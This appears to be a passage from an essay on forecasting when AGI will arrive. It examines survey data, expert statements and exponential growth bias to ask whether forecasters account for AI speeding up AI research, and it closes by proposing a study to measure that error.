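The method also fails badly when the pace changes. Applied to JASON's 1997 count of how much of the human genome had been sequenced, it predicts about 720 more years of work, but the job took another six. It has done little better for language. At the pace in Cardie's answer, language processing would have covered about a third of the distance by 2026, and at the pace in Kautz's, about 15%. Few people who have used a current language model would put its progress so low. Dollar's pessimism about robotic grasping has held up much better.

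### The same question in the 2016 survey

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in its 2016 survey, asking how long they had worked in their subfield and how far it had come in that time. From 107 usable answers, the same division gives a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The survey also asked directly when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median answer was 40 years from 2016, which is also 2056. (The later date of 2061 given earlier for this survey comes from combining the respondents' probabilities.)

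Yet 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. If they expected this to continue, they should have given earlier dates than a constant pace implies. If the pace grows by 3% a year, for instance, work that would take 40 years at today's pace takes 26. Since their dates match a constant pace, the researchers seem to have noticed the acceleration but left it out of their forecasts.

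But two medians can agree without any individual's answers agreeing. Some researchers may have given direct dates much earlier than their own progress estimates implied, and others much later. One question was also about the researcher's own subfield, while the other was about AI as a whole. A researcher might expect computer vision to reach human level soon but human-level AI to arrive decades later, because it also depends on progress in robotics. That delay could cancel out an allowance for acceleration. The survey also asked for the date in several ways, and AI Impacts found the other versions less consistent, so the exact match is partly luck.

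The answers also varied enormously with experience.

| Time in the subfield | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years (including the row above) | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Acceleration would produce a gap in this direction, because newcomers average only over the recent, faster years, but the gap probably wouldn't be this large. If the pace had doubled every decade, someone looking back over 20 years would get an answer about 1.6 times as long as someone looking back over five, but the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly six. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also overrate recent progress. With only eight people in the top row, a few unusual subfields could account for much of the remaining difference.

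The split explains part of the difference between the two surveys, because Hanson questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. His sample also covered fields, such as analogical reasoning, that the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers did not.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed a mismatch that suggests the opposite. Surveys that asked directly for a date typically got answers thirty or forty years away, while Hanson's experts reported progress that implied centuries. If researchers generally extrapolated from their past pace, the direct answers should have been far later. By the earlier formula for remaining work, doing 180 to 380 years' worth of work in 35 years requires the pace to grow by about 8% to 11% a year. Anyone who believed both figures would be allowing for much faster progress.

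Nobody showed that the same people held both views. Grace's possible explanations include that different people were willing to answer each question, and that researchers had reasons to expect acceleration that they didn't mention when asked about the past. She also suggests that people answering direct questions are prone to the planning fallacy, which would make their dates too early whatever they assumed about tools.

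She also suggests that researchers might expect the fraction completed to grow exponentially but report no acceleration because they think of exponential growth as steady. Kurzweil would count these researchers as expecting the pace to rise, whereas Hanson, by dividing, would treat them as expecting it to stay the same. To distinguish them from researchers who do expect a constant pace, a survey would need to ask how much progress respondents expect in each of the next few decades.

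### Asking forecasters about AI-assisted research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot survey that addressed the question about tools directly. The participants were eight people with experience in machine-learning research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

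They also gave the probability assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. So the superforecasters had apparently been more doubtful about AI becoming that good at research than about what would follow if it did. Both groups thought they would learn little from high scores on day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

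These forecasters clearly took the effect into account, and a probability of 8% is compatible with careful thought. But the survey raised the subject, so their answers show how they reason about AI-assisted research when prompted, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about people who are not thinking about tools when they name a date. METR also warns that some participants may have interpreted the questions differently, and that the sample is too small to represent AI experts in general.

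AI researchers can also discuss the effect in some detail when an interviewer raises it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* summarises interviews in which the possible gains included better experiments, fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis. The obstacles were limited computing power for large experiments, the time experiments take to run, and the need to collect real-world data. These are much the same factors as in the models described earlier, but without numerical estimates.

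Written explanations for forecasts come closer to unprompted reasoning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed explanations from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which then had 339 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would then choose each as the best match. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields, and 28% to choose the slow one.

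Many who leaned toward rapid progress mentioned AI improving AI. Those who leaned toward slow progress more often cited a shortage of good training data, the cost of computing, limited energy or the need for a new type of system. Murphy and colleagues don't count how many people gave each reason.

The difference between the groups could mean that pessimists overlook better research tools, but it could also mean that they expect something else to hold progress back. One panelist expected energy to be "a rate-limiter for progress in general". If energy does limit AI, faster research will not bring the date of AGI forward much unless it also reduces the energy AI needs. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words, which is enough for their main reasons but not for everything they had considered. Not mentioning better tools is therefore weak evidence of overlooking them, as it was in popular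 articles.

Some of the quoted explanations are easy to sort with the four questions given earlier. One panelist, who wrote that "AI will modify AI", was allowing for a change in tools. Several extended the measured trend in METR's time horizons. Another thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five, which is close to assuming a constant rate. A panelist who expected no AGI by 2030 wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Yudkowsky attributed nearly the same complaint to the heads of AI laboratories, but this panelist was writing about jobs AI might take over, not about the difficulty of AI research.

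In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject with a round of questions for the panel, designed around the possibility that AI will speed up AI development. A few months later it asked the panel when AGI would arrive, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

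By then, almost all forecasters must have known that AI might speed up AI research, but they may not have accounted for it when estimating when AGI would arrive.

### Four recent arguments for later dates

Karpathy, a well-known sceptic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed things AI agents still lacked, such as the ability to keep learning from experience. He said these problems were solvable but difficult, and described the ten-year estimate as his overall feeling. This is a judgement of remaining work, so it best fits the third sorting question. But he also described code editors, compilers and search engines as earlier tools that had sped up programmers, and saw AI as a continuation of them. He therefore expected tools to keep improving much as they always had.

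He had also found coding agents of little use in writing nanochat, because its code was unlike most of what they had been trained on. In January 2026 he wrote that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. This shows how quickly an experienced researcher's view of his own tools can go out of date, though it doesn't show that his ten-year estimate was wrong.

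Yann LeCun argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because AI needs to learn how the physical world works and text is a poor way to learn it. Under the fourth sorting question, this counts as an argument from present difficulty because it rests on what today's methods cannot do. But LeCun doesn't expect researchers to keep using those methods. He wants them to switch to others, and he has named hardware and software tools as a great influence on progress in the field. The fourth question therefore covers two kinds of argument. LeCun's is more like waiting for researchers to happen on the right method. Only the other kind, which holds that the work will always be as laborious as it is now, makes the fixed-tools assumption.

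Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu discussed AI-assisted research in a 2025 interview with Patel, published as *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They argued that better algorithms have historically depended on growing amounts of computing power for experiments, so a company full of automated researchers would soon run short of it. The disagreement is about how much tools will help, and a forecaster can resolve it only with evidence on whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

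The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from about 2027. In a series of essays on AI and computing, he argues that recent gains have relied on reinforcement learning and on letting models compute for longer before answering, and that further gains from either will become very expensive. He bases his forecast on how fast computing can keep growing, not on the assumption that it will stay as it is.

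So none of the four clearly assumes that tools will stay fixed. But they are a poor sample of forecasters, because all four have thought about AI progress for years and interviewers press them for reasons. A researcher who fills in a survey between other tasks may reason differently.

### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

Even forecasters who account for improving tools and recognize that progress is exponential could underestimate where it leads. Psychologists have studied this error since Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), in which participants saw a series of rapidly rising numbers and estimated a later value without calculating. In some conditions, two-thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither hearing an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor having daily experience with growing quantities helped.

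Stango and Zinman found a similar bias outside the laboratory in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). American households tended to underestimate the interest rate on a loan when given its repayments. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for differences such as income.

These results may not transfer to AI experts, who can extend a trend on a logarithmic scale. The bias also causes smaller errors in short forecasts. If a quantity doubles every year and a forecaster assumes it will grow by the same amount each year as it did last year, the forecast will be 25% too low after one year and 89% too low after five. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks, but this would be expected over such a short period with or without the bias.

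The panel's 2026 survey allows a test over a longer period. When it opened on 20 April, the best AI model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the slowest rate METR has measured for the length of tasks that models complete with 50% success. But the median expert also expected the 80% task length to reach eight hours in 2030, whereas at one doubling every seven months it would do so in the second half of 2027.

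Exponential growth bias can't fully explain that gap. If the horizon rose in a straight line at the pace the experts expected for 2026, it would reach eight hours in the second half of 2028. The experts' date is later than either projection, as if they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026.

The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, do fit a straight line. But the two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the rising cost of reinforcement learning. The first part of their forecast already looked cautious before the survey closed, because on 8 May METR added a model with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes.

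An expert who underestimates this trend is making a different mistake from the one Yudkowsky described. METR's measurements already include the effect of better tools, so the expert has underrated growth in general rather than tools in particular. Doing the calculation on paper would correct that mistake, but an expert who had forgotten about tools would need to add their effect to the calculation.

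### A study that would measure the error

A study could test for the fixed-tools assumption by asking each forecaster how long AGI would take if researchers had to keep using today's computers, software and AI assistants, and then how long the forecaster actually expects it to take. Forecasters who give the same answer to both questions, while saying they expect better tools to speed up research, are either making the error or assuming that something else will cancel the gain. A follow-up question about rising difficulty and future funding would show which.

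People who see the two questions side by side may realise what the study is about and correct themselves. So a second part should randomly assign forecasters to three groups. The first would only give a date. Before giving theirs, the second would write a few sentences about how research tools might change, and the third would write about how the remaining problems might get harder. If forecasters normally leave out changes in tools, the second group should give earlier dates than the first. The third group is needed because any prompt may push answers in the direction it suggests. If both prompts moved the dates by similar amounts in opposite directions, then most likely forecasters either leave out both factors or are easily swayed by prompts.

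The groups would have to be large because AGI dates vary so much between people. If the natural logarithm of the number of years people give has a standard deviation of 1, answers often differ by a factor of three or more, and the study needs about 315 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the 5% significance level. That is about 950 people in all, well below the number of responses AI Impacts analysed in its latest survey.

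A rougher test might need no new survey. Some people in the 2016 survey may have both estimated progress in a subfield and given a date for human-level AI, so each person's two answers can be compared. People who reported acceleration should have given dates earlier than their estimates of past progress imply, by a wider margin than people who reported a steady pace. If the margin was the same in both groups, that would be better evidence that forecasters failed to adjust than the matching medians of 2056.
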